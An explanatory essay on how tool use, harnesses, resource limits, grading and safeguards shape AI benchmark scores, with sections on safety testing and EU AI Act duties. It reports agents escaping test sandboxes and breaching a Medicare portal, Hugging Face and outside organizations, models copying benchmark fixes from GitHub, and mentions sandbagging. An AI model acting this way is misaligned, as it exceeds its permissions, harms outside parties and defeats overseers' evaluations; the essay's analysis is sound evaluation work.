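Tool calls add to the cost of running a model, but a model without tools can also cost more if it reasons for longer. To compare the two fairly, evaluators run each version at several effort levels and plot score against cost, which shows what each one costs to reach the same score. On Chartography, Anthropic found that letting a model crop, manipulate and analyze images with code can be much cheaper than having it reason more.

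Token prices help explain how that can be true. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. In an invented example, a bare model reads a 4,000-token input that includes a chart, then writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning about where a curve crosses a line. That costs about $1.23. A model with tools might instead make six crops or measurements, writing 700 tokens for each and getting 1,300 back, and then write an 800-token answer. Over seven passes it reads 70,000 tokens and writes 5,000, which costs about $0.76 even with no discount for text it has already read. With twenty crops, the cost rises to about $4.62 because the model rereads the earlier images on every pass, though caching would lower that figure considerably. The saving therefore depends on the model needing only a few well-chosen calls.

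The gain can also be judged by the cost of each correct answer. Tools doubled Fable 5.1's chart score, so a correct answer would cost the same even if tools also doubled the cost per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools break even if they add about 7% to the cost per attempt, and in mathematics the figure is under 3%. A mathematician with one important problem may be willing to pay far more than that, but a company that processes a million routine documents probably won't be, especially if its results resemble those on GDP.pdf.

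Comparing cost at similar scores also works when both models have tools. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks that the software company Cursor runs in its own harness, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort for $3.53 a task. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 67.2% only at maximum effort, for $5.69 a task.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model has the highest score on the firm's index of nine tests, which includes long jobs in a command-line environment. It is also the most expensive of the 73 models ranked on cost, at an average of $26.54 per task. It takes 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models.

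The model in that evaluation read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 103 read for every one written. At full price, the input would have cost about $226,000 and the output $11,000. Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for cached text, so the actual input cost was probably a small fraction of that. A harness that broke the cache on every pass would get the same score but cost many times as much to run.

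## What else a tool-using system's score depends on

The same model with the same tools can get different scores depending on how the harness runs the model, the form of the documents, how much time and memory the code gets, how long the model reasons, what the safety filters block and how the grader marks the answers. Together these settings make up a configuration, and a score applies only to the configuration that was tested.

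### Text or page images

The OfficeQA Pro benchmark (Databricks AI Research, 2026) has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of U.S. Treasury bulletins spanning nearly a century. Databricks, the software company that built it, reported a score of 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 69.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5 read the pages as images, while Fable 5.1 worked from extracted text, so the 11.1-point gap combines the effects of a newer model and an easier format.

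Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, scored 67.1% with extracted text. The newer model therefore seems to account for about 2 points of the gap. The other 9 come from the format and any other differences between the two companies' tests.

*OfficeQA Pro* also compares the two formats with the same model each time. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 133.

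| Model | Original PDFs | Parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (48.1%) | 72 (54.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 (36.1%) | 75 (56.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 (18.0%) | 39 (29.3%) |

Databricks had stripped the embedded text from the PDFs, so the systems had to recognize the printed figures themselves. With parsed text, GPT-5.4 answered 27 more questions correctly and Opus 4.6 only 8 more, so Opus 4.6 went from leading by 16 questions to trailing by 3. The 3-question gap could be luck, so only a company with scanned files would have had a clear favorite between these two. The paper's abstract gives a smaller average gain from parsing, 16.1% in relative terms, perhaps because that average covers more systems.

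A comparison can also change format and harness at once. In Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, Fable 5's accuracy on a new 90-question set was 14.4 points higher in Databricks' own product, Genie, than in Claude Code. The cost per attempt was $37.36 in Claude Code and about a ninth of that in Genie. In Claude Code, Fable 5 tended to try repeatedly to parse many documents, which Genie had parsed beforehand. Running Claude Code on the parsed files would show how much of the gain comes from Genie itself. Genie's cost figure also leaves out the one-time expense of parsing, and Databricks sells both Genie and the parser.

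### The harness and its tools

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Such a difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score changes when the same test is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

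Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore used reruns as a control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
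| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness led consistently across the seven models. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Still, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, though by only 1.8 on 445 mostly easier ones. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks. Liu and Han link this deficit to OpenCode not letting the model continue responses that hit the output limit.

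The harness also affected cost, and how much again depended on the model. For some models the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

Across a wide range of models, the model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range between models is 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on medical tasks and traced about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model. These proportions depend on which systems the researchers chose. If the five models had been equally good on average, the harness would have explained nearly all the non-random variation.

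Wang and colleagues also found that harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions they all answered. To test individual features, they built a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. Hiding tools behind a search step sometimes increased token use or reduced accuracy in their tests, although it had helped in Anthropic's tests with big tool collections. Its value therefore probably depends on the model and the number of tools.

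Evaluators may offer different tools on the same benchmark. The public harness for Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of law-firm tasks, has six tools for running commands and for finding, reading and editing files. Anthropic replaced them with a command line and a Python tool. A command line can do most of what the original tools do, so the effect on scores may be small, but Anthropic's system card includes no run with the original six for comparison.

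### Time, memory and tokens

Whether a solution works can depend on the computing resources available to run its code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The harness and tasks stayed the same.

At the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the resource limit cut that figure to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because the additional memory made tasks easier as well as preventing crashes. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the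 most generous.

One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing pandas and other large libraries, which can use up a tight memory allowance before they write any of the solution. A language model that writes the mathematics with Python's standard library can still succeed. The memory limit therefore favors language models that avoid large libraries, and whether that is fair depends on the computers the system will run on in practice.

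The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have matched and documented their settings. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service, but they didn't measure this.

Tight limits can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including some that didn't allow enough resources for valid solutions to finish. After the fixes, there were successful runs on several tasks that no system had solved before, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

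Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task eight hours and recalibrated the memory and processing power. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, but the token limit can still stop them. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also sometimes exceeded its output limit. Turning on the 128,000-token output setting might have helped, but the maintainers hadn't done so.

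### Effort and grading

More reasoning can lower a score if it leads the model to do things the grader penalizes. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher effort it met more of the criteria for correct code, but its overall score fell because it also made small changes nobody had requested, such as adding a comment in a neighboring file. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic published scores from runs without that instruction.

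Some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort, so the evaluator doesn't always control it directly. This is one reason Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists results for each combination of model and harness.

When a model grades the answers, replacing that model can change every score. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the systems in the same order. Anthropic used a new judge because the original, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. Readers can still use Anthropic's results to rank the models it tested, but can't compare them with the scores in the original paper.

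Graders also need a rule for runs that produce nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on the public leaderboard for Toolathlon Verified and 79.9% in Anthropic's own test. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 attempts, the harness produced no record of any work, and the leaderboard counted these as failures. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 78.9% and close most of the gap.

The pass mark can change a conclusion about harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted as a pass, that pattern disappeared (the correlation was +0.16).

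### When another model answers

When Anthropic's safety filters stop a request to Fable 5, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from an older model, depending on the settings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points.

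The higher figure describes the product with the substitute switched on, and the lower one without it. Both are useful, but neither measures how well Fable 5 itself would have done on the refused questions.

Another option is to compare systems only on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Across all tasks, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. The restricted comparison keeps Opus 4.8's work out of the score, but it also drops many science tasks, because those were most likely to trigger the filters. Claude Code records a switch of model in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who reads only the answers could miss it.

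Researchers studying what a model's weights can do get a better estimate from a version with fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but more safeguards and ran in the same harness at the same effort. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's score. A customer deciding whether to buy Fable 5.1 still needs the 55.8%, because it measures the product they would use.

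Evaluators also have to choose how to count substitution. In a test where several agents worked together to rebuild programs, the substitute completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but under 1% of all turns. A reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how much of the work Fable 5.1 did.

### Finding the answers during a test

A search tool can find a test's answers, which contaminates the test even if the answers were never in the training data. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. If a model could solve half the tasks by itself and copying the fix always worked, copying at that rate would raise its score from 50% to about 86%. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off network access. This works well for code repair, since the system already has the files it needs,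 but it isn't possible in a test of web research.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites about the exam in both the search and page-fetching tools. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript and flagged any that seemed to take an answer from a source about the exam, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic also restricted the fetch tool after internal tests showed that a model could use it to reach beyond the sandbox.

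A blocklist covers only the sites that someone has found, so it can miss a translated question or a copy in a student's notes. The transcript review may catch some of these, but the reviewer is also a model, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many cases it misses. It can also be unclear whether a model researched an answer or copied it, because the question's author may have taken the answer from a published paper that any diligent researcher would find. Marking a contaminated answer wrong could understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the question without the page. A new attempt with that page blocked would be more informative.

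Benchmark developers can test for the problem in advance. Without the Treasury documents, the leading models answered under 5% of the questions in *OfficeQA Pro* from memory and under 12% with web access, so most questions required the documents. For the second version, Databricks removed questions that a model could answer from memory or by searching the web. But Databricks has since put the benchmark online, where later systems may find it. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

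### Separating the model from the tool

The right setup for a comparison depends on its purpose. To find the best model, an evaluator should give every model the same tools, inputs and limits, and preferably use several harnesses, because any one harness may suit a particular model. To find the best product, the evaluator should run each model in the harness and with the safeguards that customers will get. To measure a tool's value, the evaluator should compare results with the tool on and off, keeping everything else the same.

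The Snorkel AI leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes scores from product harnesses and from Terminus 2, a harness built by the benchmark's developers. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code. Comparing those two scores compares products, each a model combined with a harness. Fable 5 scored 80.5% in Terminus 2. Its two scores each have a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the 3.3-point difference between them could be due to chance.

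Changing one component at a time shows its effect in one setting, but that effect may be different for another model. To find out, the evaluator can test every model with every tool setting. Suppose two models answer 200 questions about sales files that are short enough to paste into the prompt, with and without Python. These scores are invented:

| | Without Python | With Python | Effect of Python |
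|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| B's lead | 10 | 20 | |

Python raises scores by 25 points on average, and B leads A by an average of 15. Python helps B by 10 points more than it helps A, and this difference is the interaction. If someone had tested only A with Python and B without it, A would have seemed 10 points better, even though B is better in both conditions.

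Wang and colleagues use a formula that applies to any number of models and harnesses, and it works equally well for tool settings:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the harness or tool, γ is the interaction, and ε is the difference between one run's score and the average for that combination. In the example, μ is 67.5. B is 7.5 points above the average and A is 7.5 below, while scores with Python are 12.5 above the average and scores without it are 12.5 below. For B with Python, μ, α and β add up to 87.5, and the remaining 2.5 points of the 90 are the interaction. This is a quarter of the earlier 10 because the formula spreads the interaction over all four combinations. If the 90% is an average over several runs, ε is the difference between each run's score and 90%.

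An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the random errors of four scores. With one attempt at each of the 200 questions, and treating the attempts as independent, the standard errors are:

effect of Python on B: √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 200] = 4.1 points

interaction: √[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 200] = 6.3 points

The 30-point gain for B is far too large to be chance, but a 10-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Repeating the test averages out the luck of single runs but can't correct for an unusual choice of questions. Adding questions helps with both problems. For harness comparisons, Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

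### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test or to see why another result differs. For Model B in the invented example, the disclosure could fit in a short table:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does Python help with sales files? |
| Model | Model B, November 3 version, high effort, no substitute model |
| Harness | Version 2.4, at most 50 passes |
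| Tools | Python with pandas, or none; no network access |
| Input | The same rows in the prompt in both conditions, plus a CSV file for Python |
| Limits | 30 minutes, 8 GB of memory, 64,000 output tokens |
| Grading | Exact to the cent; timeouts count as failures; attempts lost to server faults get a rerun |
| Contamination | New files, not online before the test |
| Runs | Four per question, with results for each |
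| Cost per question | $0.09 without Python, $0.05 with it |
| Records | Full transcripts and tool logs |

The benchmark's version belongs in the report too. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that show what to do with old results. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun the systems, for example because the tasks or memory limits have changed. A change in the second means they can regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third means the old scores are still valid.

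Outsiders can use transcripts to check for copied answers, crashed containers and work done by a substitute model, which they can't detect from a percentage score. But publishing transcripts can spoil a private test, because the next system may find the questions and answers online. An evaluator could give the transcripts to a few independent reviewers and wait to publish them until the test is retired.

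## Safety tests and rules for models that can be given tools

Suppose a developer tests a model without tools, finds nothing dangerous and releases it. Another company then connects the model to a command line, a browser and a customer database. The weights are the same, but the system can do things that the test didn't cover.

Tools also make a model's errors more harmful. A faulty database command that would delete last year's sales records does nothing as text in a chat, but it deletes them if the harness runs it with write access.

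Safety testers therefore have to find out both what a model could do with good tools and how a particular product behaves. These need different tests:

| | Capability test | Product test |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Could this model carry out a serious cyberattack? | Does this sales assistant ever delete records or leak data? |
| Tools | The best the evaluator can supply | The ones customers get, with the same permissions |
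| Safeguards | Off or reduced | On |
| Usual measure | Success in at least one of several attempts | Harmful outcomes per session |

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score is for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, so it is closer to a measure of what the model can do. OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are closer to a test of the product.

In a capability test, success in 5% of attempts can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. In a product test, rare harm is hard to catch. If 1,000 sessions pass without a harmful outcome, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 sessions (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At 0.3%, a service with a million sessions a day would have 3,000 harmful outcomes daily.

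### Elicitation and gains without retraining

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. It can include better prompts, a better harness, more tools, more time and extra training on similar tasks. A weak effort, called under-elicitation, makes the model look less capable than it is. The model may also deliberately underperform during a test, which is called sandbagging.

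Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training. They sorted these into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (roughly, the harness), choosing among several solutions, and generating data. Because each method helps on different tasks, they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, the gain g is the number for which:

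S(C) with the enhancement = S(g × C) without it

For example, if a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a browser, and a similar model needs five times the training compute to reach 55% without one, the browser's gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

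These figures came from published results rather than new experiments, and the models are now old. The unit also doesn't work for some tools. No amount of training lets a model send an email without tools, so an email tool has no finite gain on that task. For current models, the benefit varies so widely between tests that an evaluator can't estimate a score with tools by multiplying the score without them by a standard factor.

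The finding still matters for regulation because so many people can make these improvements. A rule that applies only to companies that can afford a huge training run would not cover a small team that builds a better harness. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded from the same review that policy may need to anticipate later enhancements when a model is first developed or released.

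### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of testers

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, but the EU has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and says xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

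That chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and lists tools and scaffolding among the things evaluators can adapt. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model and "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

The expected context includes products the company is planning or considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out that use for its own model. For example, if rival models already run inside email programs, a company that tests its new model only in a chat window would probably not meet the Code's requirements. The Code doesn't require testing with every existing tool.

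The Code deals with later improvements partly by requiring a safety margin. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for under-elicitation and for abilities that improve after the assessment. It also has to describe the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same test results.

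If new tools materially undermine the safety argument, the company must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. When the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Adding a calculator would rarely require an update, but adding unrestricted access to a command line and the internet might. A company must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

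The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited. It must describe how the company elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could use those samples to spot cases where the model failed because the sandbox lacked a library.

Companies' published accounts of their tests vary in what they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' disclosures with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four of the eight companies (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) aren't on the Commission's list of signatories. The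 comparison covers models from 2025, and companies may have done more than they disclosed.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published text for a company safety framework based partly on the Code. The text calls for full evaluations and for lighter tests at set points during development and deployment, with strong elicitation and safety margins. This arrangement works well for tools because a company can run a short test whenever it adds a tool and save the full evaluation for important changes.

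### Model and system in EU law

The AI Act separates models from systems much as engineers do. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI system uses a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

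The introductory text of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts to it, for instance a user interface. By that standard, the weights of Fable 5.1 are part of a model, and Claude Code is a system.

AI agents have no separate legal category. The Commission considers them subject to the rules for both models and systems. It adds that a model's tool use "can be decisive" when regulators decide whether to designate it as a systemic-risk model. A model with modest text-only scores could therefore face the stricter duties that come with this designation if it is unusually good at using tools.

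The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but it requires companies to consider the software that others may foreseeably build a model into. It also lists access to tools as a source of risk. A company therefore can't meet these requirements by testing only the bare model, even if others make the rest of the system.

### When one company supplies the model and another the tools

Suppose a software firm builds a sales assistant on Anthropic's model and connects it to email and a customer database. Under the Act, Anthropic is the model's provider, and the software firm is a "downstream provider" because it builds the model into a system. A retailer that uses the assistant in its business is a deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that obligations can apply separately to the model and the system.

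Which authority supervises a system also depends on whether the same company made both the system and its model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose model comes from the same company or corporate group. The software firm's assistant uses Anthropic's model, so the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would normally supervise the assistant.

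The software firm's duties depend on what the assistant is for. If it screens job applicants, it may count as high-risk and need a formal assessment. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Adding a tool could be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't foresee the change and the change affects whether the system meets the requirements. The July amendment postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

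An assistant that only totals sales and sends reports is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act. The Act bans practices such as harmful manipulation and may require the firm to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't seem to require the firm to test what the model can do with its new tools. That leaves the assessment to Anthropic, which may not know about the email connection. The Code asks a company to document how others have built its models into their systems, but only as far as the company is aware of it. A contract that requires the firm to report powerful new tools would help, as would permission limits in the firm's own database.

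### The Medicare breach and the Commission's questions

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that the agent was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that it accessed public and non-public files.

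The assignment sounds harmless, and a model without tools could only have written about the portal. It was dangerous because the agent could act on a live government server. A safety assessment that covered only the model and the task would have missed this. Assessments should also record the agent's permissions, which networks and accounts it can reach, which actions need approval, who can stop a run, and how soon someone reads the logs.

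According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about two months after the breach, while reviewing logs from earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

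For comparison, the Code gives companies five days to send the AI Office an initial report after they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A company can fill gaps in the report later, so it doesn't have to finish investigating first. But this deadline is for reports to European authorities, and it wouldn't by itself have required the company to notify Australia. It also starts only when the company learns of the incident, so it doesn't address the two months when the logs went unread.

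The European Commission has been asking about two other incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

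The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a company could argue that an unreleased model in a test falls outside the law. Under *Recital 97*, the exclusion applies only to models used solely for those purposes, and a model must comply once it is on the market. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend largely on whether the model in each incident was already on the market in some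 form.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a Code that covers risks during development, though a voluntary code can't extend the Act's reach. The exclusion makes sense for a prototype that writes text in a closed laboratory, but much less for an agent with live internet access, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

Good elicitation makes containment harder. A test of hacking ability needs strong tools, few safeguards and many attempts, all of which make an escape more dangerous. The Code lists sandboxes as a protection against a model copying its own weights outside them, but a sandbox also has to protect outsiders from the test. Evaluators can replace live websites with copies on a closed network. The copies cost money to build, and a model that recognizes them as fake may behave differently than it would on the real internet.

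### How many tools to test

Testing every combination of tools is impractical. Twenty optional tools allow 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, even without varying the model's effort or the harness. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. To limit the burden, it calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and lets companies reuse assessments that still apply.

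Testing a model with a small set of powerful tools usually makes more sense than giving it every tool at once, because models choose worse when they have too many. A command line, a code interpreter and a browser can replace many specialized tools, so a model that fails at dangerous tasks with all three and a good harness probably won't become dangerous when someone adds a calendar tool. Tools that provide something new, such as control of laboratory equipment or access to confidential data, need their own tests.

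Such a test can easily make ordinary use look riskier than it is. A model might complete an attack in one of five attempts when its safeguards are off and experts have built its harness. That result is little evidence of the risk when an accountant uploads `sales.csv` to a sandbox with no network access. A regulator who treated the two cases alike might restrict a useful product for no benefit.

Testing only the accountant's product can instead miss risks the model poses with other tools. The product could pass thousands of sessions because it has no way to reach another computer, even though the same model could break into one in another company's harness. The developer therefore needs to run the capability test before selling the model to people who will choose their own tools.

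## What the system's success shows about the model

When a chat system correctly totals 40,000 sales with a code interpreter, the interpreter does the adding. The language model generates the program one token at a time, like the rest of its output. The model may also have contributed the plan that made the adding useful, by choosing to group the rows by month and sum the `amount` column. Saying that the model has gone "beyond next-token prediction" combines separate claims about how it generates output, what the interpreter computes, and what the model plans.

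"Beyond next-token prediction" is wrong as a description of the model, since an interpreter doesn't change how the model produces text. It is true of the system but unimpressive, because any chat program with a calculator attached does more than predict tokens. How much of the planning the model does also varies. If the user pastes in a program and asks the system to run it, the results are as correct as if the model had written it, but the model has contributed almost nothing.

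### Shanahan on models and systems

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that people use the term "large language model" both for the model and for the system around it. The "bare-bones" model only computes which words are likely to come next. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it returns "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to follow. Shanahan accepts that such a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, in the way an encyclopedia contains knowledge without believing it.

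Shanahan holds that belief requires the ability to check a statement against the world and to change one's mind when the evidence contradicts it. A bare model has no access to anything outside its input, so Shanahan considers it a category mistake to ask whether it has beliefs. The question at least makes sense for a whole system, although Shanahan still concluded that a simple chatbot has no beliefs.

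Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says this was a point about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects some readers' interpretation that chatbots are "just" predictors and could never have beliefs. In Shanahan's example, a person can look inside a pot and report whether it contains water, but a text-only chatbot can't look. Caution about the word becomes gradually less necessary as a system gains the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run Python or control a robot.

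The failed call on the sales file, where an error message gave the model the real column names, is a modest example. By Shanahan's standard, it is fairly natural to say that the system found out the column's name. Saying that the model now knows the name would be misleading, because the model doesn't retain it after the conversation ends.

It is less clear how much credit for the correction belongs to the model and how much to the rest of the system. The harness only passed the error message to the model, and the model itself responded by predicting the change from `sales` to `amount`.

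Shanahan finds it harder to say whether such systems reason. Logic works the same way whatever the subject, so lack of contact with the world is no objection. The worry is whether a model's written argument can be trusted, since it may contain an invalid step that looks just like a valid one, whereas a theorem prover follows valid rules of inference by construction.

### Marcus on code interpreters

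The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs both neural networks, which learn from data, and symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. He calls this combination neurosymbolic AI. For example, a symbolic program can apply the rule y = 3x + 2 to every x, but a network trained on examples of the rule may fail on numbers unlike those in the examples.

*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) presents the code interpreter as proof of this view. Python is a symbolic system, so a language model that calls it is part of a hybrid. Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once credited all recent progress to data and none to "people putting programs inside". In Marcus's view, OpenAI then put programs inside its own system without admitting it.

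Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. According to Scientific American, the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself and 38.6% with tools. But those tools could include web search as well as code. Search helps by supplying facts that others have written down, while code helps by applying rules exactly, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the 13.2-point gain. Marcus also read the chart as a sign that models without tools were near their limit. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 60.9% on the exam without tools, far above Grok 4's score with them.

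Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) extended the argument to Claude Code. Leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus describes as classical symbolic AI. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak can't show that, because every harness is a program full of if-then rules, so harnesses that perform badly would also count as neurosymbolic. Supporting the conclusion would require running the same model with and without that component.

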